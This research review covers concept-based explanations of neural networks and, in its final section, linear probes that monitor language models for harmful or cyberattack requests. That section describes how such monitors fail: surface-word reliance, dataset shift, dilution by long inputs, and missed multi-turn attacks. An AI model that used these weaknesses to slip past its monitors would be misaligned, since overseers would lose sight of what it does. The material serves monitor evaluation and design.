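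The TCAV score often did not stabilise in the same way, because a derivative close to zero can change sign, and so change the score, however precise the vector becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several separate sets of random images, which reduces its variance in proportion to the number of sets.

This reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of the choice of dataset. As N grows, the vector approaches a limit that depends on where the random images come from. In the example with chairs, a million images from each dataset would only give (5, −4) and (5, 4) more precisely. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) stress in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept, and they use this dependence to construct an attack on the method.

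Yan and colleagues propose a similar check for neuron labels. They repeatedly resample one concept dataset, with some images repeated and others left out, and relabel the neuron each time. This produces a set of candidate labels with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one. The guarantee assumes that the right concept is on the concept list and that the images are a random sample from the distribution of interest. Resampling Pascal a hundred times could give "horse" every time without revealing that ADE20k would give "pool table".

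### Vectors that carry more than their label

Even a perfectly stable concept vector can represent more than the concept it is named after. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on computer-generated images of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. The vectors were somewhat similar when only triangles could be red, and almost the same when red and triangles always occurred together.

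The second network's task included recognising striped triangles, for which colour was irrelevant, but "red" still received a high TCAV score. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use colour. This perfect accuracy makes the high score look misleading, although red could still have made a small contribution.

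The vector can also encode location. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the resulting vector represents stripes on the left. Researchers can use this to test whether position matters to the network, as Nicolson and colleagues did, but it can mislead them if they haven't noticed the pattern. Suppose the engineer's photographs come from a city where cycle lanes are always on the right of the picture. Her "bicycle" vector may work poorly in a country where people drive on the other side, even though bicycles look the same there.

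The explanation can also depend on the layer. For one standard image classifier, Nicolson and colleagues measured how well TCAV scores from different layers agreed about whether a concept counted for or against a class. Agreement was usually good, averaging 0.868 on a scale where 1 means all layers agree, but 14% of concept-class combinations scored 0.5 or lower. A researcher who reports only one layer may therefore report a result that other layers contradict.

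### What annotators decide in advance

Someone also has to choose the examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues studied this choice in a melanoma classifier, using skin images with expert labels. With random images as the contrast, vectors for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had explicitly marked as lacking the feature, but concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar vectors. For example, "regular vascular structures" was closest to "irregular vascular structures", probably because both vectors used the same contrast images and so partly represented the presence of any vascular structure. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

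In a concept bottleneck model, annotation choices affect the network itself. In the bird data that Koh and colleagues used, every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so a crow photographed with its wings hidden is still labelled "black wings". A network can therefore get every concept label right by identifying the species and outputting its attributes, without using the wings in the photograph. It might then predict "black wings" for a crow with white ones. Labelling only what is visible in each photograph would penalise this shortcut, but it would also bring back the noise of the original annotations.

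There is some evidence that bottleneck models take this general kind of shortcut. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raman and colleagues in which some of these models predicted concepts from parts of the image far from the relevant object.

### Hard concepts and long lists

A larger dataset with more labels might seem to solve several of these problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues report two findings that complicate this.

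Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room, which would be odd if beds were harder to recognise than bedrooms. To compare how hard concepts and classes are to recognise, the researchers trained linear classifiers for the concepts on features from an image network. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when the true examples come near the top of a ranked list, and adjusted it for differences in base rate. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five leading concepts in one explanation of it scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

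This comparison somewhat favours the classes. Every layer of the scene classifier was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on existing features, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. A concept could score badly because it is small, rare or poorly labelled, even if a network trained to find it would succeed. Repeating the test with features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. The result therefore casts doubt on the idea that the network finds the bathtub and then infers the bathroom, at least where linear classifiers can barely find the bathtub, but it doesn't prove that the network doesn't use bathtubs at all.

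Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested human readers. They recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or with example images instead. Participants had to mark which concepts were present. They found 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the list had 8, 61.0% when it had 16 and 56.8% when it had 32, while the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds.

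However, the longer lists hardly changed how well people's answers predicted the classifier's output. Applying the explanation to the concepts participants had marked gave the right class out of four about 64% of the time for all three lengths. With example images instead, participants chose the right class 60% of the time, with less effort. When participants could choose lists of 4 to 64 concepts and saw how often each was correct, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

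Ramaswamy and colleagues call 32 concepts an upper bound, but their evidence supports a preference better than a hard limit. They note that developers looking for a fault may accept longer lists than the participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The limit also applies only to the concepts people read, so the engineer could have a computer score a thousand and look at the top ten. She would then need some assurance that the other 990 don't matter.

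### Matching the dataset to the training data

As a remedy, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing a concept dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they kept the scene classifier's features, reset its last layer and retrained that layer on each concept dataset to imitate the original predictions. The new layer reproduced 75.7% of the predictions when trained on ADE20k and 63.7% when trained on Pascal, so ADE20k seems closer to the original data. For a bird model whose concept images came from the same source as its training images, the figure was 89.3%.

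The shortfall in these figures reflects what the new layer failed to learn from the available images, since the original last layer reproduces every prediction from the same features. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the figures as a strict upper limit on how much of the model each dataset can explain. Dataset size may account for part of the shortfall, because Pascal has only about 28 images for each of the 365 classes, before any are set aside for testing.

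The remedy is hard to apply. Few large datasets have concept labels, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge, and outside researchers may not have access to the training data. There is little guidance on what makes a dataset suitable. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (2025) observes that researchers have focused on designing probes and largely overlooked the data.

Even a dataset that perfectly matched the training data would leave two difficulties in open-ended use. First, it would reproduce any misleading associations in that data. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the network's own training images linked red to triangles, so more images of the same kind could not have separated the two vectors. Second, a dataset that matches the training data does not necessarily match the places where people use the system. The engineer's vehicle may have learned from one city and then drive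 in another with a different mix of bicycles, pedestrians and parked cars.

Rare concepts are hard to measure with a dataset that matches the training data. If wheelchairs appear in one training photograph in a thousand, a matched dataset of 10,000 images contains about ten photographs of them. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, estimates of AUC converged much more slowly for a concept this rare than for a common one. Adding several hundred wheelchair photographs could improve the estimate, but the dataset would no longer match the training data, and the added photographs might share a background or camera angle that ends up in the concept vector.

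None of these later studies repeats the original comparison between ADE20k and Pascal, but there is recent evidence that the dataset still matters. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested concept explanations for images of the eye on four datasets. Explanations based on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, were highly reproducible on two of them, while concepts for lesions or blood vessels were more consistent on others. A check on one concept and one dataset is therefore weak evidence about other concepts and datasets. The engineer would do better to repeat her analysis with a second, independently collected set of photographs and treat any label that changes as unconfirmed. A label that stays the same is better supported, though both sets could still contain no wheelchairs.

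## What happens when behaviour depends on a concept that is not on the list?

Besides repeating her analysis on a second set of photographs, the engineer can check how much of the network's behaviour her list accounts for. If the scores for "person", "chair" and "bicycle" predict nearly every "stop", there seems to be little left for a missing concept to explain. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a completeness score, which measures how sufficient a set of concepts is for predicting the output.

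### Measuring completeness

The calculation starts with concept scores that measure how closely an image's activation matches each concept vector. A small extra network, g, tries to rebuild the full activation from these scores alone, and the rest of the original network then computes an output from the rebuilt activation. If the concepts capture everything that matters, this output should be about as accurate as the original one. The completeness score is

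η = (A_c − A_r) / (A_f − A_r)

where A_c is the accuracy with rebuilt activations, using the best g that training can find, A_f is the accuracy of the original network, and A_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose the vehicle's network is right on 90% of photographs, the rebuilt version on 86% and a random guess on 50%. The list then has a completeness of 36/40 = 0.9.

Omitting a single concept can reduce the completeness score to zero. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model outputs "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. If one concept is missing from the list, the others together predict the output no better than a coin flip. In a film-review classifier, by contrast, four concepts found by a training procedure reached a completeness score of 0.97.

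Even on familiar data, a high score doesn't show that the rebuilt network makes the same mistakes as the original, because the score compares their accuracies. It also doesn't show what triggers the output. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, the main term of the score reduces to how often one could guess the output from the concept alone. If the vehicle stops in 95% of images with a person and proceeds in 95% of images without one, the result is 0.95, whatever in the images makes the vehicle stop.

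### Why a high score does not carry over

The guess works only as long as the concept keeps company with the real cause. Suppose the vehicle's braking force is y = a + b, where a measures how prominent a person is in the image and b measures how prominent the markings of a pedestrian crossing are. Both have a variance of 1, but only a is on the engineer's list. Most people in her labelled photographs are at marked crossings, so a and b have a correlation of 0.8. She looks for the multiple of a that best predicts y, which is

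Cov(a, y) / Var(a) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

The share of the variance that this explains in the labelled data follows from the variance of y and the variance of the error, y − 1.8a = b − 0.8a:

Var(y) = 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6
Var(b − 0.8a) = 1 + 0.64 − 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36
1 − 0.36/3.6 = 0.90

An explanation that accounts for 90% of the variance looks nearly complete. The vehicle then moves to country roads, where people and markings are unrelated, so the correlation is 0:

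Var(y) = 1 + 1 = 2
Var(b − 0.8a) = 1 + 0.64 = 1.64
1 − 1.64/2 = 0.18

The same explanation now accounts for 18%, although the network still computes a + b. The coefficient of 1.8 combined the true effect of a, which is 1, with 0.8 that came from its correlation with b. If the engineer refitted the explanation on the country roads, she would get a coefficient of 1 and explain 50%. Updating the coefficient would therefore recover 32 of the 72 lost percentage points, but she cannot recover the other 40 without b. If the correlation had reversed to −0.8, the variance of the error (2.92) would be about seven times that of the braking force (0.4), so predicting the average every time would be more accurate.

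Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, measured this kind of failure in a setting where they knew which concept was missing. They generated pictures of two fictional types of robot, and a model had to tell the types apart by their body parts. It mattered, among other things, whether the feet were pointy or flat. The feet came in ten subtypes, but the training pictures contained only six, and the concept list named those six individually, as annotators might if they had seen nothing else. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had one of the other four subtypes. These robots should score "no" on every foot concept, so the list cannot be used to record whether their feet are pointy or flat.

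The researchers then set every concept score in a bottleneck model to its true value. The model classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. When the list included foot shape itself, the figures were 93% and 91%. Correcting the scores by hand can't close the gap, because they are already right. The problem is unusually easy to notice in this case, since a robot with no listed type of foot should look odd to anyone who reads the scores.

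### How a score comes to carry unlisted information

A missing concept should at least lower a bottleneck model's accuracy, but leakage can remove this warning by letting concept scores carry information beyond their labels. This is possible because a label is only yes or no, while a score is usually a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a vehicle's model is trained both to match the labels and to get the output right. It could learn to give "chair" a score of 0.91 for ordinary chairs and 0.97 for wheelchairs. Both scores count as "yes", so concept accuracy barely falls, and the second part of the model can learn to stop the vehicle only when the score is above 0.94. The vehicle then stops for wheelchairs but not for ordinary chairs, while its explanation mentions only a chair.

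Some models are designed to carry more information about each concept than its label does. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers computed from the image, as well as a probability that the concept is present. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with ordinary bottlenecks on the bird data, first with all 112 attributes and then with a random quarter of them. The ordinary bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.5%, while the concept embedding model's fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%, which was still better than a standard network without any concepts. The concept embedding model's accuracy alone would therefore hardly reveal that three quarters of the attributes were missing.

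Leakage may also grow when concepts are left off the list, because no remaining score is supposed to carry the useful information they would have covered. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which leaving out relevant concepts sharply increased leakage. It proposes a training penalty that limits how much information about the input the scores retain. The penalty reduced leakage even after the researchers had removed a large share of the concepts. It keeps the scores closer to the concepts they are named after, but it can't supply the missing concepts.

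### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced a measure that compares the model's score for a concept with the human label. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ_i is the model's score, c_i is the true label and y is the correct output. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the output. Suppose "stop" and "proceed" are equally common, so that H(y) is 1 bit. If the true "chair" label provides 0.10 bits about the output and the model's "chair" score provides 0.35, the leakage is 0.25. A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts and asks whether two scores share more information than their labels do.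 *CBM-Bench* (2026), a recent guide to evaluating bottleneck models, still uses the first measure and averages it over all concepts.

The subtraction can hide errors that cancel out. If a poor detector loses 0.05 bits of real information about chairs and gains 0.05 bits about wheelchairs, the result is zero. The measure also needs true concept labels, so the engineer can compute it on her labelled photographs but not on the images the vehicle captures later.

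Other tests measure accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept scores to yes or no. This keeps the model's yes-or-no answer for every concept, so a model that relied only on the named concepts should lose little accuracy. In models whose concepts or concept labels came from automated tools, accuracy fell by about as much as it did when they inserted the true labels. In one of these models, inserting true labels for all concepts reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The predictions depended on information in the scores that rounding removed.

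*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a harsher test, in which the researchers give every training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random and retrain the model. The labels then contain no information about the image, so any accuracy well above chance must come from leakage, meaning information the labels don't supply. The researchers' own model showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but a label-free bottleneck, a widely used design that obtains its concept scores without human annotation, leaked strongly.

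### High accuracy with meaningless concepts

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a simple reason why some models of this kind hardly need their concepts. Many recent designs compute the concept scores as W_c h, where h is the activation of an existing image network and W_c is a table of weights. A second table, W_f, turns the scores into an output. The whole calculation is

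W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = W h

which is the formula of an ordinary linear classifier on the activation. If the list is long and varied enough for the concept directions to span the whole activation space, W can be any linear classifier at all, and the names attached to the rows of W_c make no difference. (A list of ten concepts would still restrict it.) Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and in another test with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a task with 100 classes.

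Their remedy is to calculate the scores with a small non-linear network, so that the two tables no longer collapse into one. With this change, swapping sensible concepts for random strings lowered accuracy on the same task by roughly 25 percentage points. This is an improvement, because the choice of concepts now matters. However, the model with sensible concepts was right on about 85% of images, so the one with random strings must have been right on about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. Even with the non-linear network, a great deal of information about the class still leaks through scores that mean nothing.

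Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a list before training. A vision-language model scores how well each image matches each concept. They then convert the 100 highest scores to probabilities and calculate their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and highest, at ln 100 ≈ 4.61, if all 100 match equally well. On the 100-class task, entropy was 3.66 for sensible concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The measure clearly identifies an irrelevant list, but it doesn't help to find a missing concept, because "person" and "chair" may both stand out in a photograph of a wheelchair user and produce a low value.

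Tapli and colleagues raised accuracy on the 100-class task from 82.3% to 85.5% by training the bottleneck to imitate a classifier that has access to the full activation. The unrestricted classifier reached 91.3%. Training the bottleneck this way may also reward leakage, which they say researchers still need to investigate.

### Leakage poisoning

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that confining a model to its listed concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy, so an engineer who cares more about safe driving than tidy explanations might accept leakage. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed that the leaked information can become harmful when the images change, and that it then undermines human corrections, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

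In an ordinary bottleneck, a person who corrects the concept "chair" replaces its score with 0 or 1. Once she has corrected every concept, the second part of the model receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clear one. A concept embedding model instead computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only selects between them. If the image is noisy, the selected list may be unlike anything in training, and the prediction can be wrong even when every concept is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, with all concepts corrected, the concept embedding model was significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, while the ordinary bottleneck was equally accurate on both.

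They propose a model named MixCEM that reduces the extra information when an image seems unfamiliar. It represents concept i as

e_i = ē_i + (1 − H(p_i)) r_i(x)

where ē_i is a fixed list of numbers learned in training, r_i(x) is an adjustment computed from the image x, and p_i is the predicted probability that the concept is present. There is one such representation for "present" and one for "absent". H(p_i) is the uncertainty of the prediction in bits. At p_i = 0.5 the uncertainty is 1, so the adjustment disappears and only the fixed part remains. At p_i = 0.99 the uncertainty is about 0.08, so 92% of the adjustment remains. During training, the researchers also drop adjustments at random and reward the model for predicting well from the fixed parts alone.

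MixCEM's largest gain came on a dataset of 50 animal species, with only 10% of the 85 concepts available. On noisy images with corrected concepts, it was up to about 48% more accurate than the concept embedding model and 41% more accurate than a variant designed to respond well to corrections. On clean images before corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the concept embedding model, at 88.7% compared with 90.1%. MixCEM also did better with blurred, shrunken and distorted images. Neither model is robust without human help. With a quarter of the bird attributes and noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds and the concept embedding model 24.1%, compared with about 74% for both on clean images.

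The design relies on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images. Noise tends to make it uncertain, but a wheelchair might not. If the model is 99% sure that the wheelchair is a chair, it keeps nearly all of the adjustment. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that an expert can't correct a concept that the shift has made unrecognisable to her, so the poisoning may persist. They add that when the concept list is incomplete, the corrected model does not always recover its full accuracy.

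The robot experiment suggests why extra information can fail even if nothing is wrong with the image. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on a concept embedding model's representations of robots with unfamiliar feet, and it identified whether the feet were pointy or flat with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The model had picked up the missing property, but in a form that its second part had never learned to use. The researchers tested three designs that let information bypass the list, but did not test MixCEM. None of the three did better than an ordinary network after perfect corrections.

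### Adapting the explanation to new data

One can change the concepts when the data change, instead of letting unlisted information through unexplained. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal account of how to do this. Its models compute linear concept scores from the activations of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data.

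They distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. A low-level shift, such as blur or noise, changes the pixels but should leave the distribution of concept scores as it was. A concept-level shift changes that distribution, for instance when the animals in the pictures move from water to land, but should not change the distribution of predictions. They call a concept list complete if a single classifier on its scores can produce the same distribution of predictions in the old and the new data. This is a stronger demand than the score of Yeh and colleagues, which concerns one set of data. In the braking example, a and b together would pass, because y = a + b holds in the city and in the country, while a alone would not. (Read literally, the definition also admits a classifier that always gives the same answer, so we have to add that the classifier must be accurate.)

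A bottleneck can then fail in three ways:

- Noise or blur changes the concept scores although the concepts in the image are the same.
- The scores change correctly, but the classifier relies on relationships that no longer hold.
- The list is incomplete, so no classifier on its scores would work in both settings.

The method, CONDA, has one adaptation step for each failure. It uses only unlabelled images from the new setting and a statistical summary of the old concept scores for each class. Because the images have no labels, CONDA first creates substitutes called pseudo-labels. Two classifiers based on the foundation model each predict a class for every image, and CONDA treats the more confident prediction as correct.

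The first step adjusts the existing concept vectors. It tries to make the scores of each new image resemble the old scores for its supposed class and differ from those for other classes, by minimising log(D_own / D_other), where D is a distance that takes the spread of each class into account. A penalty keeps the vectors close to their original positions. The second step freezes the vectors and refits the weights that turn concept scores into a prediction, so that the predictions match the pseudo-labels. The third step adds new vectors, called residual concepts, with weights of their own. The output becomes

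f(x) = W C h + b + W′ C′ h + b′

where h is the activation, C and W contain the existing concept vectors and their weights, C′ and W′ contain the new ones, and b and b′ are constants. CONDA fits the new vectors to the pseudo-labels, with a penalty if they resemble one another or the old concepts, and a reward if the images that score highest on each vector match it closely.

Choi and colleagues report their largest gain, of up to 28%, on a dataset named Waterbirds. Its training images always show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and its test images swap the backgrounds. One bottleneck model classified 97.8% of the original images correctly but only 32.0% of the swapped ones, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. CONDA raised accuracy on the swapped images to 60.7%. The reported 28% is therefore a gain in percentage points, and the model is still only moderately better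 than chance.

The residual concepts do not seem to have been the main reason for this gain. For concept-level shifts like this one, refitting the weights alone did about as well as the full method, and sometimes better. In a separate comparison on pictures of cats and dogs in new surroundings, the residual concepts raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.6%. After adaptation on Waterbirds, land concepts counted in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues rightly regard this as a sign that the explanation reflects the new data. But the coefficient of 1.8 has only been refitted for a new correlation, so the model still judges a bird partly by its background and would need another adaptation if the backgrounds changed again.

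The accuracy of the pseudo-labels also limits CONDA. One of the two classifiers that supply them was only 61.1% accurate on the swapped images, almost the same as the adapted model. With true labels instead, CONDA reached 95.4%, though this could come largely from reversing the association between background and label. On most of the other datasets the gains were smaller, about 1 to 10 percentage points. CONDA sometimes reduced accuracy when the concept vectors came from the training procedure of Yeh and colleagues, which rewards both completeness and interpretability. On corrupted photographs of everyday objects, for example, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.1%. On pictures of cats and dogs with heavy added noise, CONDA's first two steps reduced one model's accuracy from 89% to 68%, because the pseudo-labels were poor. So CONDA helps mainly when the foundation model classifies the new images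 more accurately than the bottleneck does.

### Can a person check what a residual concept means?

A residual concept is learned from a random starting vector, so it has no name. Choi and colleagues name it automatically from a list of candidate words. For Waterbirds, they looked up "bird", "water" and "land" in ConceptNet, a public database of relations such as "a bird has wings", and collected the related terms. A vision-language model then scored how well each term matched each test image. Choi and colleagues compared each term's scores across all the images with the residual concept's scores, and accepted the closest term as the name if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.8.

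Three of the five residual concepts on Waterbirds were named "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which are parts of a bird that the original list did not cover. Landbirds and waterbirds both have these parts, so their presence can't distinguish the two classes. If the vectors help to separate the classes, they must carry something more specific, such as a kind of beak, or something the name doesn't describe. The names also come from another fixed list. A search that starts from "bird" will tend to return parts of birds, and a property that ConceptNet does not connect with the three query words cannot become a name.

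Choi and colleagues rely on the similarity score, but a person could also check such a name by looking at the highest-scoring images, describing what they have in common without seeing the proposed name, and testing that description on new images. Yeh and colleagues had 20 people do the first part of this check on artificial images, where five known shapes determined the output. Participants saw the ten image patches closest to each vector that the method had found, and they identified all five shapes. With the other methods tested, people identified between about three and four. Discovered vectors can therefore have meanings that people recognise, at least when the true concepts are simple shapes. CONDA does not guarantee this, and its vectors keep changing with each new batch of images, so someone would have to repeat the check.

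Accuracy can also conflict with clear naming. When Choi and colleagues varied the number of residual concepts on Waterbirds, accuracy was highest with five, but the vectors matched their names best with four.

### What triggers an addition?

CONDA adds a preset number of new concepts without first testing whether any are missing. Choi and colleagues suggest choosing that number by stopping when a new vector nearly duplicates an earlier one. When explaining an existing network, the engineer can better detect a missing concept by predicting the vehicle's behaviour from the concept scores and comparing the prediction with what the vehicle does, which requires no human labels. On the country roads, the share of the variation in braking that her explanation doesn't account for would rise from 10% to 82%.

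That rise could have any of the three causes that Choi and colleagues list. The engineer can test for outdated weights by refitting them to the vehicle's recent behaviour. If the explanation then accounted for 90% again, outdated weights would be the likely cause. In the example it accounts for only 50%, which suggests that a concept is missing or that a more complicated formula would fit better. If a missing concept is closely correlated with a listed one, she gets no warning until the correlation breaks, perhaps the first time an empty wheelchair rolls into the road.

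A bottleneck model's output is computed entirely from its concept scores, so detecting a missing concept requires comparing the model with something else. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a second classifier, trained on the same activations but not restricted to concepts. In each round, it uses inputs on which the two disagree to find the concept that best explains the bottleneck's current failures, and adds that concept to the list. Candidates come from a pool of concepts that another method has found without labels. On six image and two text datasets, this produced shorter lists than earlier annotation-free methods, with accuracy close to that of the unrestricted classifier. *AnyBottle* makes this comparison while building the model. The comparison could continue after deployment, but two classifiers trained on the same data may well make the same mistake on a new kind of input, and the comparison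 would then miss it.

In other designs, a person starts the change. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) covers models whose concept list grows when someone adds new output classes. It warns that in earlier methods, a new concept could influence predictions about old classes even though its detector had not been trained on images of those classes. A "wheelchair" detector trained only on new photographs might, for example, change how the vehicle responds to bicycles. The proposed method uses stored statistical summaries of the old images to work out how much weight the new concept should have for each old class. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers ways to edit a deployed model's concepts, concept labels and training data without retraining it from scratch. Both methods reduce the work of making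 a change once someone knows it is needed.

What triggers the addition of a concept also affects who names it. A person who adds "wheelchair" because she has seen the vehicle mishandle one already has the name and can collect examples to test it. An algorithm that reacts to errors or disagreements finds a direction in activation space, which someone or something must then name. The engineer could combine the two by having the algorithm select the recordings where her explanation fits the vehicle's braking worst, then watching them herself. If several show wheelchairs, she can add the concept and check it on new recordings, including some with empty wheelchairs and some with people in ordinary chairs.

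## Do probes trained on labelled text hold up in real use?

A company with a widely used language model has too many conversations to read, so it may use probes as monitors. It trains a probe on labelled text, runs it on live conversations, and raises an alarm whenever the probe's score passes a threshold. Researchers have closely tested probes meant to detect harmful requests, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack, and probes meant to detect deception by the model.

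A probe used as an alarm can be useful without explaining the model's behaviour, but it still has to detect the labelled concept in conversations that look nothing like the labelled text.

### What does a probe for harmful requests learn?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests in one public dataset from ordinary instructions in another. The probes used the activation at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each input. On held-out examples from the same two datasets, every probe was more than 98% accurate.

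The probes did much worse on harmful requests from other datasets. The accuracy of one probe, trained on activations from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.4% on AdvBench. Across seven models and two training sets, no probe recognised more than 43.4% of the harmful requests in either dataset, while guessing would have caught about half. The probes still classified 79% to 95% of new harmless instructions correctly. They had evidently learned some difference between their two training datasets, and the new harmful requests resembled the harmless ones in that respect.

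Wang and colleagues had a separate language model replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. Changing the phrasing as well raised accuracy on two of the datasets from 21–37% to 83–100%. The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets, so high accuracy there required very little understanding of harm.

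Yet three of the models classified at least 96.5% of the requests in each dataset correctly when the researchers asked them whether the requests were harmful, so these models could make the distinction even though the probes had not extracted it. Part of the collapse in the probes' accuracy may also come from the threshold. If all scores shift downwards on a new dataset, a fixed threshold misses nearly all the harmful requests, even if they still score higher than harmless ones. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a probe failed to separate the two kinds of request or only had its threshold in the wrong place.

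Probes rely less on alarming words when the same ones appear in both the safe and the unsafe training prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts matched in this way. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, so they picked up something beyond vocabulary. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, this advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged as unsafe 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

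Tsatsos also kept the text the same and changed the model. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions built from those models. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across both sets of prompts. In these model families, switching to a new version hurt the probes less than switching to a new source of prompts.

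Some requests would remain difficult however they were worded. A security researcher may need to examine harmful instructions to build a filter against them, and the text alone may not show who is asking or why. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests matched by topic, and its title describes the probes as "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". That description fits the probes in both studies above, which can often detect that a request touches on something dangerous but are much worse at distinguishing whether answering it would do harm.

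### From short prompts to very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind prepared for Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled short examples, but users can submit inputs of up to about a million tokens, such as several codebases with one question at the end. To imitate these long inputs, the researchers inserted harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

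Their simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

where n is the number of tokens, x_j is the activation at token j and w contains the learned weights. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores +10 and every other token scores −1. With 10 other tokens, the average is (500 − 10)/60 ≈ 8.2, which clearly indicates harm. Among 899,950 other tokens, it is (500 − 899,950)/900,000 ≈ −1.0, which looks harmless. In the actual test, this kind of probe missed 99.1% of the harmful requests in long inputs, compared with 13.7% of the short ones.

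An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can together still outweigh them. If each harmful token in the example counts a thousand times as much as each unimportant token, the weighted average is still negative, at (500,000 − 899,950)/949,950 ≈ −0.4. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes this weighted average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

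score = max_t [ Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j ], with both sums over j = t − 9, …, t

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its weight. The full probe uses ten sets of learned weights. The rest of the input can no longer dilute a harmful passage, because ten tokens from inside the passage score +10 however long the input is. When trained only on short inputs, this probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks.

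Taking a maximum can instead cause false alarms on long inputs, because they have more places where a harmless passage might score highly by accident. If each run of ten tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, and the runs were independent, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would cause at least one about 59% of the time. The selected probe flagged only 1.2% of the long harmless inputs, but a variant that took maxima over single tokens flagged 82%. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked well, missing 1.3% of the attacks, but was 22 times as expensive.

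A better architecture solved only the problem of length. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes also need training data from diverse sources. Their own training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks and conversations that become malicious over several turns. The selected probe still missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns, compared with 9% of the short ones. No single probe was best on every kind of test data.

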